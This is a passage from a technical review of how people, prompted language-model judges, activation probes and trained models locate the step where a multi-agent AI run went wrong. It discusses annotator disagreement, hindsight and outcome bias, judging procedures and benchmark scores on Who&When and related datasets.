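Agreement in MP-Bench looks much worse. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked as a mistake, all three marked only 16.2%. Two marked 27.8%, and the remaining 56.1% had a single mark. The same numbers can be put in a less gloomy way. If one annotator marked a step, the chance that a second annotator had marked it too was about 48%:

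(0.162 × 3 + 0.278 × 1) ÷ (0.162 × 3 + 0.278 × 2 + 0.561 × 1) ≈ 0.48

The denominator counts all marks, and the numerator weights each mark by the share of the other two annotators who agreed with it. Even 48% is low for people with five to ten years of relevant experience who had passed an interview and a trial, but marking every mistake leaves far more room for disagreement than naming one. If an agent repeats the same failed search five times, an annotator who overlooks the repeats disagrees with the others on several steps at once.

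Wang and colleagues compared two definitions on 88 Who&When runs. They looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, without consulting the human labels, and then compared its step with the labelled one. The two steps matched in 40 runs. In 37, the earliest fault came before the labelled step, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agent acted on it at the labelled step. A developer who fixed only the labelled step in such a run might leave the bad assumption in place.

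In the other 11 runs, the origin came after the labelled step. Wang and colleagues checked these runs by hand and found that most of the human labels pointed to a real error that the agents later repaired. If they are right, those labels are wrong even by the dataset's own definition, because correcting an error that the agents repaired anyway would not have rescued the run. However, their own annotations came from a language model, so the comparison gives reason to question the human labels but cannot establish which annotations are right.

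### Is there one correct step?

In and colleagues argue that it is often a mistake to look for a single correct step to blame. In their example, one analyst thinks a team of agents should have started by searching the web, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The analysts blame different steps because they have different ideas of a good run. In and colleagues therefore keep every annotator's answer and rank the steps by how many people marked them, giving unanimous choices the highest priority for repair.

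Their disagreement figures are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because the annotators were told to judge whether each action was correct, not whether correcting it would have changed the outcome. Most errors in a failed run are not decisive, so annotators could disagree about many of them and still agree on the one that caused the failure.

Another problem with ranking steps by votes is that the number of votes measures how easy a mistake is to see rather than how much damage it did. An obvious but harmless slip, such as a misspelled search that the agent immediately corrects, may get three votes, while a subtle false assumption gets one.

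Some of the dispute comes from definitions, so reviewers who agree on everything that happened in a run can still name different steps. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch it lets it through, they blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until then. In the rainfall run, this rule would select step 9 if a separate checking agent had read the header there. Taken literally, though, their formal definition would select step 12, because the agent can still go back for the right file until it reports its figure. The formula in Who&When selects step 4.

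A shared definition would remove that kind of disagreement, but readers would still disagree about what would have happened after a correction and what the agent should have done. The first question has an answer, even if no reader can be sure of it, and running the agent again can sometimes supply evidence. On the second, In and colleagues have a point, since a task with several good solutions may have several defensible answers.

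How much reviewers can reasonably disagree about which step is the error probably depends on the task. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on one step in customer service runs, perhaps because a service policy leaves little doubt about what an agent should do. For open-ended research or web tasks, a short list of candidate steps with reasons is likely to reflect the uncertainty better than a single step number. Benchmark designers can still score a single step, as long as they state which definition they use and accept that some answers marked wrong are reasonable.

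### Hindsight bias

An error often seems obvious to reviewers once they have located it. This impression is partly justified, because later steps contain evidence of the error, but it may also partly reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a known outcome was.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Three of the four endings were false, so any effect could not depend on the ending being true.

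Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. Students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

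The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance at 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Students who were given no ending rated it at 4.28.

People who know an outcome can reasonably judge it somewhat more probable, since it is evidence about the forces that produced it. Fischhoff therefore asked another group who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people who knew the outcome also overestimated what others had known without it. The bias is this failure to reconstruct how things looked before the outcome was known.

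FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) replicated the second experiment with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, including a preregistered one by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the original experiment was hard to replicate. An 11-point effect may therefore not appear in every setting.

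Knowing how an agent run ended may affect a review more by changing which details seem relevant than by changing how likely that ending seems. Wang and colleagues judged that evidence against an error was already available when the agent made it, but their annotator had read the whole failed run. A detail among hundreds of lines of output may stand out only because the reader knows it will matter. The judgements could still be right, but testing them would require readers who see only the run up to the error and have to spot the contradiction themselves.

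### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested this on 20 students, who rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a patient had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

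Across seven such pairs, students rated decisions with good outcomes 0.70 points higher. Since every student saw both versions of each case, many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Even so, students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in only 9%. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not influence their ratings, but they let outcomes do so anyway. This finding has more support than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, also found that outcomes affect how people rate decisions.

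An agent can take a reasonable risk and be unlucky. Suppose an agent needs rainfall data, but the weather service's website is down, so it uses a mirror site that matches the official data 99 times out of 100. If the mirror's data is wrong this time, a reviewer who knows that the agent's answer is wrong may mark the choice of the mirror as a mistake, though the same reviewer would probably not mark it in the other 99 runs. Using the official file would have changed the outcome, but that does not make using the mirror a bad decision. A developer who banned the mirror in response might make the agent fail more often.

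Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad choice when the evaluator does not know what the decision maker knew. Their participants had all the relevant information, so the outcome should not have affected their judgments. This is another argument for keeping complete records. A reviewer who has only the agents' outputs must guess what an agent saw, and may reasonably let the failure influence the guess. With the full inputs, the reviewer can judge the decision directly and needs the outcome only to work out which decisions mattered.

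### Safeguards

The simplest way to guard against both biases is for the reviewer to read the run first without knowing its outcome. Someone else removes the score, the reference answer and, where possible, the final result, and the reviewer marks mistakes before learning how the run ended. This only works if the set also includes successful runs, because a reviewer who receives only failures already knows how each one ended. The people who labelled Who&When and TraceElephant were in that position. The MP-Bench annotators also worked with the correct answer, and their files included a field that showed whether the run had reached it.

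Hiding the outcome makes the error harder to find, because the reviewer also loses the reference answer. When Chen and colleagues withheld it from the language model that had scored 30.3% on naming the right step, accuracy fell to 26.1%. A sensible compromise is to read the run twice, first without the outcome and then with it, and keep both lists of mistakes. Anything that appears only on the second list deserves a closer look, because the reviewer may have found new evidence, such as a failed test that points back to an earlier edit, or may just have become less forgiving.

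The second safeguard is to judge each step only on what the agent had seen by then. The reviewer uncovers the log one step at a time and records a verdict before moving on. It helps to record whether a step was a mistake at the time and whether it caused the failure in separate columns, because later evidence can change the second answer without changing the first. Covering the later steps is safer than trying to ignore them, since Fischhoff's participants could not ignore an ending they had already read.

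Language models have an advantage here because a developer can give a fresh copy of the model only the prefix, so it doesn't know how the run ended. A model that does see the ending may show hindsight or outcome bias. When In and colleagues use a model to grade explanations of errors, they instruct it to check whether each explanation avoids "hindsight knowledge", but they do not test whether this instruction has any effect. The drop in accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured shows that the reference answer helps a model match the human labels, but it does not show whether the model is biased, because the people who wrote those labels knew that the runs had failed. If their knowledge biased the labels, a model with the same bias would score higher.

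Reviewing successful runs also tests whether a suspected cause distinguishes failures from successes. Suppose an agent skipped a check of its data in 40 of 50 failed runs. If it also skipped the check in 38 of 50 successful runs, the omission probably doesn't explain the failures. If it skipped the check in only 5 of the successful runs, the omission would be a much better candidate, although harder tasks might still account for both the omission and the failures. Chen and colleagues could have made such comparisons, since they collected 380 runs to obtain their 220 failures, but their benchmark contains only the failures.

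## Asking a language model to find the error

Developers want language models to review failed runs because reviewing thousands by hand is too slow. The simplest approach is to give a general-purpose model the log and ask it which step went wrong. On short logs, the best models of October 2026 identify the step labelled as the error about half the time, roughly double the best result from 2025. On long logs, they identify it 25% to 39% of the time.

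### Three procedures and a hybrid

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built the hand-labelled Who&When dataset, also introduced three ways of putting the question to a judge.

In the whole-log procedure, the judge reads the task and the complete log at once, then names an agent and a step and gives its reason. For the rainfall run, this takes one call to the model, which includes all 12 steps.

The step-by-step procedure first gives the judge the task, step 1, and a question about whether that step contains an error. If the judge answers no, it gets steps 1 and 2 and a question about step 2, and so on. The procedure stops at the first yes and returns that step. If the judge answers yes when the agent downloads the file for the wrong year, the procedure returns step 4. If it first answers yes when the "2024" header appears, the procedure returns step 9, because each question covers only the latest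 step and the judge can't go back and mark the download as the error.

Binary search halves the log repeatedly. The judge reads steps 1 to 12 and decides which half contains the error. If it picks steps 1 to 6, it reads only those and chooses again. It might then narrow the range to steps 4 to 6, then 4 to 5, then 4, which takes four calls in total. Every choice is final, so a judge that starts by picking steps 7 to 12 can no longer reach step 4. Even the right choice removes context, because the judge can't see the header at step 9 after the first call.

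In the hybrid method, the judge uses the whole log to name the responsible agent, then checks that agent's steps one at a time. Suppose a search agent downloads the rainfall file and an analyst prints the header in step 9. Once the judge has named the search agent, step 9 is no longer a candidate.

The procedures differ a good deal in cost. Suppose a log has n steps of T tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the task and instructions take C tokens. The judge then reads:

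Whole log: C + nT

Step by step, stopping at step k: kC + T × k(k + 1)/2

Binary search: about log₂(n) × C + 2nT

A step-by-step judge that stops at step 4 of the rainfall run reads 4C + 10T, which is less log text than the whole log's 12T. If it finds no error, it reads 12C + 78T. On the long logs in Who&When, the whole-log procedure used 17,106 tokens, binary search 34,659, step-by-step judging 87,720 and the hybrid 149,177. The hybrid used more tokens than its two parts would have used in total if run separately, probably because its second stage skips other agents' errors and so reads further before stopping.

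### The 2025 results

Zhang, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, as the main judge. The 126 short logs, from automatically assembled teams, have 5 to 10 steps, and the 58 long logs, from Magentic-One, have up to 130. The table gives step accuracy with and without the reference answer in the prompt.

| Procedure | Short logs, with answer | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, with answer | Long logs, no answer |
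|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 14.2% is the average of the four step-by-step figures, so it mixes very different conditions.

The 19.1% figure for random guessing on short logs looks too high, which makes the whole-log judge appear worse than guessing. A random guess on a log of eight or nine steps is right about 12% of the time, and it would reach 20% only if every log had five steps. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 11.9% for random guesses on the same 126 logs. By that standard, the whole-log judge did about as well as chance, and the step-by-step judge with the answer did about twice as well.

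The methods differ by only a few runs on long logs. The percentages are consistent with a total of 57 or 58 runs, which means that when given the answer, the step-by-step judge was right on four runs and the whole-log judge on three. Without the answer, the step-by-step judge was right on five and the whole-log judge on two. The hybrid was right on 12.3%, or about seven runs.

The whole-log judge was much better at naming the responsible agent. When given the task's correct answer, it was right on 54% of short logs and 55% of long ones, against 35% and 34% for the step-by-step judge. It also came closer when it missed. On long logs it landed within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time, against 33.6% for the step-by-step judge, and it was already ahead when the allowance was two steps. A five-step allowance is generous, since it covers up to 11 steps and some of the "long" logs have only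 five. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway might well prefer the whole-log answer.

All three procedures did worse as logs grew longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues sorted the long logs into five groups by length. In the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for every procedure. The step-by-step judge's accuracy fell the most. Each group has only about a dozen logs, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

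Models trained to reason at length before answering did not solve the problem. On long logs, OpenAI's o1 reached 10.3% accuracy when given the whole log and 13.8% when judging step by step, but DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below GPT-4o with both methods. Asking the judge to explain its choice helped. Without that request, step-by-step accuracy on short logs fell by 4.4 points.

### What the step-by-step judge knew

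The whole-log and binary-search prompts both reveal that the run failed, but the step-by-step prompt does not. It describes the conversation as "ongoing", asks whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the work, and tells the judge not to be overly critical.

A step-by-step judge detects errors rather than predicting them, because it sees each step before judging it and is never asked whether the next step will go wrong.

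The experiment is still an imperfect test of how well a judge would detect errors in a live run. In half of the conditions, the prompt contains the correct answer, which nobody monitoring a live run would have. All the logs come from failed runs, so the scores don't measure how often the judge would flag a run that would have succeeded.

### Why a judge that saw less was more exact

GPT-4o found the exact step of the error more often when it read only a prefix of the log than when it read the whole log, even though later steps often expose earlier mistakes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to models' difficulty in finding a detail in a long text. That may be part of the explanation, but the gap was widest on logs of at most 10 steps, which contain little text to search.

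The step-by-step judge's lead on short logs seems to depend largely on the reference answer. Without it, the lead shrinks from 13 points to less than 2. A judge that is given the right answer and checks one step at a time can flag a step as soon as it contradicts that answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the answer helped every procedure, but in their table the whole-log judge scored slightly lower with it on short logs.

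Miscounting may also contribute, though the paper doesn't test this. The whole-log judge has to return a step number, and its prompt explains with a small example that the count starts at 0. The step-by-step judge only outputs yes or no, and the program records the number. If the whole-log judge identifies the right message but miscounts by one, its answer is not an exact match, which would fit its better results on near misses.

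A procedure that stops at the first objection also favours early steps, and Wang and colleagues found that the errors in Who&When tend to come early. In *CatchBench*, a rule that ranked steps by position alone placed the labelled step in its top three in 51.6% of the short logs, compared with 34.6% for a random ranking.

Newer judges mostly reverse the 2025 result. *CatchBench* tried all three procedures with ten models on the 126 short logs, and these six show the pattern:

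| Judge | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 39.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Small | 13.5% | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Nova Micro | 12.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The seven strongest judges did better when given the whole log than when going step by step, and the three weakest did worse. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance (only Llama 3.3 70B did clearly better with the whole log), so the evidence is mainly the pattern across judges. The comparison also slightly favours the whole log, because judges saw up to 1,500 characters of each step with that method, compared with 1,200 for step by step and 900 for binary search.

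Showing the judge the whole log also worked better than going step by step on much longer runs. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, averaging 73 messages each. The judges knew that the run had failed and what wrong answer it gave, but not the right answer. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 38.3% of runs with the whole log, 31.3% step by step and 39.0% with binary search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, the whole log beat step by step by 6 and 9 points, respectively. In this collection, 45.9% of the errors fall in the last third of the run, which puts a judge that stops at the first suspicious step at a disadvantage. The labels may favor errors that language models can spot, though, because a model proposed candidate errors before a single person decided each label.

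*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) repeated the procedures on Who&When and confirmed the old result for GPT-4o. Judging step by step scored 20.6% on short logs and 13.8% on long ones, compared with 14.8% and 6.9% for judging the whole log. With a newer 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, judging the whole log scored higher on short logs and judging step by step scored higher on long ones. Binary search was especially erratic, scoring 9.7% with GPT-4o and 59.9% with the small Qwen model on another set of logs. One possible reason is that a judge that always picks the earlier half ends up at the first step, which gives a high score if the errors are there.

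The most likely explanation is that a weak judge benefits from a narrow question, while a stronger one can use the later evidence. No procedure is best in every case, so a developer with a few dozen labelled failures would do better to try all three than to rely on published rankings.

### Current scores

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent results on Who&When.

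| Judge | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

The paper doesn't give the number of test runs, but it was probably 63 for short logs and 28 for long logs. Every reported percentage matches a whole number of runs out of those totals, such as 32/63 = 50.8% for short logs and 11/28 = 39.3% for long ones. Those totals would be about half of each part of Who&When, which makes sense because the researchers needed the other half to train classifiers.

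If so, the models can't be ranked. The best and worst models differ by six runs on short logs and four on long ones. The 95% interval for the top score is about 40% to 64% on short logs and about 24% to 58% on long ones.

The procedure behind these scores is also uncertain. The paper calls it "direct prompting", but the scores it lists under that heading for its seven smaller models are identical to their step-by-step scores elsewhere in the paper. The large models probably worked step by step too, in which case they might have scored slightly higher if given the whole log at once.

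Other measurements support the short-log range. In *CatchBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials when given the whole log. In *FALAT* (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% on short logs and 18.9% on long ones, which puts it between the 2025 and 2026 results.

A perfect judge would not score 100% on this dataset. In the long runs that crashed on a content filter, a judge that pointed to the crash would usually be marked wrong, because most of the human labels attribute the error to a different agent. Scores could also be too high, because the logs and labels have been public since 2025 and newer models may have seen them in training.

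### Reading the answer from a model's activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Zheng and colleagues tested whether these numbers contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in the model's answer. They used seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Each model read a log once, and the researchers kept its activations x at the last token of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

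s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is x rescaled to a standard range. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled logs, where the target is 1 for the labelled step and 0 for all others. Because each log has only one labelled step, that step gets extra weight in training, and in nine-step logs it counts as much as the other eight together. For a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

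The table compares the probes with the best of three prompts for each model. The prompts were whole log, step by step, and one that resembled the hybrid.

| Method | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Graft | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The probe beat the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of log. On short logs, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.6%, which is in the range of the frontier models, while the model's own answers reached at most 14.3%.

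Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information but fail to express it. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the prompted models were given none. A probe can learn the annotators' habits, such as where in a log they tend to place the error. Position can't fully explain the probes' results, since the position rule in *CatchBench* got only 15.9% on short logs, but Zheng and colleagues include no position-only baseline of their own.

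The choice of layer could also have inflated the scores. The researchers trained a separate probe at two points in every layer, so a model with 28 layers has 56 probes, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the probe that scored best on the test runs, luck alone could add about 10 points with samples this small.

Part of the probe's advantage may come from how it picks a step. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at step 4 reflect only steps 1 to 4, the same prefix that a step-by-step judge sees. But the probe scores every step before choosing the one with the highest score, whereas the judge stops at the first step it flags as an error. A judge that rated every step from 0 to 100 and then picked the highest-rated one might narrow the gap without access to activations.

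The graft is meant to get the information into the model's own answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads (the components that control which earlier text a model draws on) that concentrated on the labelled step in the training logs. Up to five of these heads then voted for a step in each new log. The researchers adjusted other heads, those that most influence the answer, to make the model more likely to give the number of the winning step. This beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log type.

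This result is weaker evidence of unexpressed knowledge than it seems, because the intervention supplies the number that the model is meant to write. It does show that the heads' vote is informative, but choosing those heads also required labels. For a developer with labelled runs and an open model, either method could shortlist suspicious steps with little compute. Zheng and colleagues tested both only on Who&When, so it is unclear whether a probe trained on one system's failures would work on another's.

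## Automated review with added structure or training

With a plain prompt, a judge has to infer from the log which rules applied, how the steps depended on each other, and what a normal run looks like. Several newer methods supply some of this information by checking steps against explicit rules, mapping the links between steps, or training on earlier runs. In the broadest comparison on Who&When, the best of these methods identified the exact step where the error occurred in 53% of failed runs, while plain prompting of the same model did so in 18% to 32%. Most of that lead disappears if an answer within three steps of the error counts as correct.

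### Checking steps against rules

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write tests, called constraints, that an agent's run has to pass. Some constraints apply to the whole run, and the model writes these from the descriptions of the agent's tools and the agent's written policy, if there is one. The model writes others at each step, using the task and the steps so far.

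Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In one example, a shop assistant calls a tool for product details and reports that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx recounts the options in the tool's response and compares the two numbers. Ordinary code can run a check like this, while a language model handles checks that need judgement. AgentRx logs each violation with its step number and the evidence. A judge then reads the run, the log and a checklist of nine kinds of failure, and identifies the step where the error occurred. It can disregard a violation if the context explains it.

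In the rainfall run, a useful constraint would have the guard "this step displays a data file" and the assertion "the file covers 2025". If the year first appears in the header, the run violates the constraint at step 9. The judge then has solid evidence of an error but still has to trace it back to step 4.

The first version of AgentRx had 115 hand-annotated failed runs. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reported gains over prompting of 23.6 percentage points in locating the failure and 22.9% in naming its cause. The revised paper has 170 runs and a more informative comparison, which tests the same GPT-5 judge with and without the violation log.

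| Failed runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Nine other task settings | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

When each group is weighted by its number of runs, the violation log adds about 6 points, or 11 more correct answers out of 170. The paper's headline 75% is a relative gain over adapted Who&When prompts, using AgentRx's best configuration for each group of runs. For the cloud incidents, that configuration was the checklist without the violation log.

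Rules may have helped so much on the retail runs because that agent had a written policy. The gain also depends on the judge. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the violations alone lowered accuracy on these runs from 29.1% to 27.4%, but the violations and checklist together raised it to 34.2%.

Reviewing a run cost $0.05 with the judge alone and $0.18 with a version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once after reading the full run. On the 45 mixed runs, adding violations from this version lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 47.4%. The scores in the table come from a more expensive version that writes constraints at every step.

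Barke and colleagues also look for the first failure from which the agents do not recover, which differs slightly from the decisive error. In one Who&When run, the original label is step 3, where a web agent did not open a document. The agents recovered by switching to a file agent, so Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where the file agent tried to read a file that did not exist.

Rules are a poor way to catch an agent's omissions, because it is hard to write a test for something like a question the agent never asked. A third of the retail failures happened because the agent lacked information it needed from the user. The judge put none of these in the right category, whether or not it was given the rule violations. By contrast, the violations raised its accuracy on misread tool outputs from 67% to 100%, because a program can compare an agent's claim with the data.

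A real violation can also lead AgentRx to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. AgentRx focused on step 51, where a content filter blocked a request and the run ended with an unsupported answer. This failure resembles the crashes that Wang, Wen and colleagues found in other Magentic-One logs. The annotators instead blamed the earlier mistake about the PDF.

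### Following dependencies between steps

A violation at step 9 is easier to trace to step 4 if the reviewer knows which file step 9 displayed and where that file came from. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps such links before choosing a step as the source of the error.

Some links between steps follow from the format of the log, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model works out the format, and a program then finds the matching pairs. The model finds other links by reading the content, for example where a calculation uses a number from an earlier search. It reads long logs one segment at a time, with summaries of the other segments. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and how later steps used it. In a final call, the model compares the suspicious steps and considers what correcting each one would change,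 without running the agent again.

In one example from Who&When, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant used it to compare the rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of the correct six. DeFA connected the steps as 12 → 16 → 19.

DeFA worked backwards from step 19, which only passed on the count from step 16. Step 16 relied on the table from step 12, so either the table was wrong or the assistant had misread it. The table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the assistant had put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The table was right, so DeFA attributed the error to step 16, which matches the human label. If the table had omitted *Demon Slayer*, the same reasoning would have traced the error to step 12.

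The links seem to help. When Deng and colleagues removed them from the final call but kept the same candidate steps and text, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, and DeFA picked it in about 63% of those.

*FALAT* describes another dependency method, which starts with a written description of how the agents should solve the task. The description is based on the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer, but none of the steps in between. This is meant to keep the judge from adopting the agent's mistaken assumption. For the rainfall task, the description would probably include finding the 2025 file, and it would be written before the judge saw seven competent steps of work on the 2024 file.

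FALAT then labels the relations between pairs of suspicious steps. One step may follow up on another, correct it, repeat it or introduce a new error, and some steps have no effect on later ones. Averaging the wrong year's data is a follow-up to downloading it, so FALAT traces the error back to step 4. If the agent had later fetched the right file, FALAT would have removed step 4 from the list. FALAT keeps at most three candidates and checks whether correcting each one would have given the right answer.

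### Do the scores share a test?

FALAT's best step accuracy on Who&When was 46.0% on the short logs and 29.1% on the long ones. When FALAT's designers reran CHIEF, an earlier dependency method, with the same underlying models, it scored 37.3% and 17.0%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CHIEF, reported 52.0% and 29.3%, both higher than FALAT's scores.

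All these scores come from Who&When, but sharing a dataset isn't enough to make them comparable. Scores also depend on the underlying model, and a second team may set up a method less well than its designers did. CHIEF also retrieves worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two question sets that the Who&When tasks draw on. If those solutions covered some of the test questions, they could have raised CHIEF's original score.

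Deng and colleagues offer a better comparison because they tested eight methods on the same 184 Who&When runs with the same three models. The table shows five of them with GLM-5.2. In ErrorProbe, several agents propose and check explanations, working backwards from the symptoms.

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, plain prompt | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
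| Binary search, plain prompts | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA had the highest exact accuracy with all three models. However, counting answers that are one step off as correct raises the plain whole-log prompt's accuracy by 29 points and DeFA's by only 4. With the plain prompt, the judge often seems to have found the right place but given the number of a neighbouring step. It may have miscounted, or chosen an instruction instead of the step that carried it out. When answers up to three steps off count as correct, DeFA leads by only 3 points with GLM-5.2, and the plain prompt leads by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

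DeFA makes about nine model calls per run, compared with one for the plain prompt. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway gains little from it, but a program that needs the exact step, perhaps to restart the agent from there, gains much more.

The advantage of checking rules also depends on the dataset. Deng and colleagues tested the methods on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection whose creators inserted the errors. With GLM-5.2, AgentRx found the exact step in 68.0% of them, the plain whole-log prompt in 69.7% and DeFA in 80.3%. Every method scored far higher here than on Who&When, so inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

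Dependency methods still do poorly on long runs. DeFA's accuracy on Who&When was 45.8% for runs of 11 to 32 steps but 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130 steps. On the shorter runs, it was 12.5 points ahead of the next best method. One missed link can break the chain between an early error and its effects. FALAT summarises a run in separate windows, so it can miss links between distant parts. Omissions are probably also difficult for dependency methods to locate, because an action that never happened has no links to follow.

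### Training on labelled failures

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to locate errors, rather than giving a general model more guidance. They automatically generated the labelled failures used to train the small model.

For a run that failed, a language model with access to the correct answer proposed a better action at the first step, and the agents continued from there. If the run still failed, the model tried the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled as the error. For a run that succeeded, the researchers corrupted one step and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was labelled as the error. This produced over 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent systems. Some labels may be wrong, because a single re-run can succeed by luck.

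The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. It received a reward for each answer in the required format, with half the weight on naming the right agent and half on getting close to the right step. If the answer was d steps away from the label, the step part of the reward was:

exp(−d²/2)

An exact answer scores 1, a miss by one step scores 0.61, and a miss by two steps scores 0.14. Near misses therefore still give the model a useful signal, which they would not under exact matching.

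Without the reference answer, training raised step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short Who&When logs and from 3.4% to 20.7% on the long ones. Neither set was part of the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues emphasise that their model, AgenTracer, beat much larger ones by up to 18 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the short logs and got only one fewer of the 58 long runs right. Newer models with plain prompts have since overtaken both models on short logs.

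In a case that closely resembles the rainfall run, the agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. A web agent retrieved a file for the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake only became apparent at step 11. The untrained Qwen model attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4's analysis pointed to a possible deeper cause behind step 6, and AgenTracer identified step 2 as the source.

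A trained model can be weak on kinds of failure that were rare in its training data or that leave few clues. On held-out runs from AgenTracer's pipeline, step accuracy was 57.6% for maths but only 18.9% for coding. Deliberate corruptions may also look different from the mistakes agents make on their own.

Once AgenTracer is trained, a small model only has to read the log once. Preparing the training data takes much more computation, because every label requires at least one new run and often several. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with eight H100 processors.

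### Training without labelled steps

Developers usually know which runs succeeded and which failed, even if nobody has labelled the steps. Some methods use only these outcome labels to learn from a model's activations.

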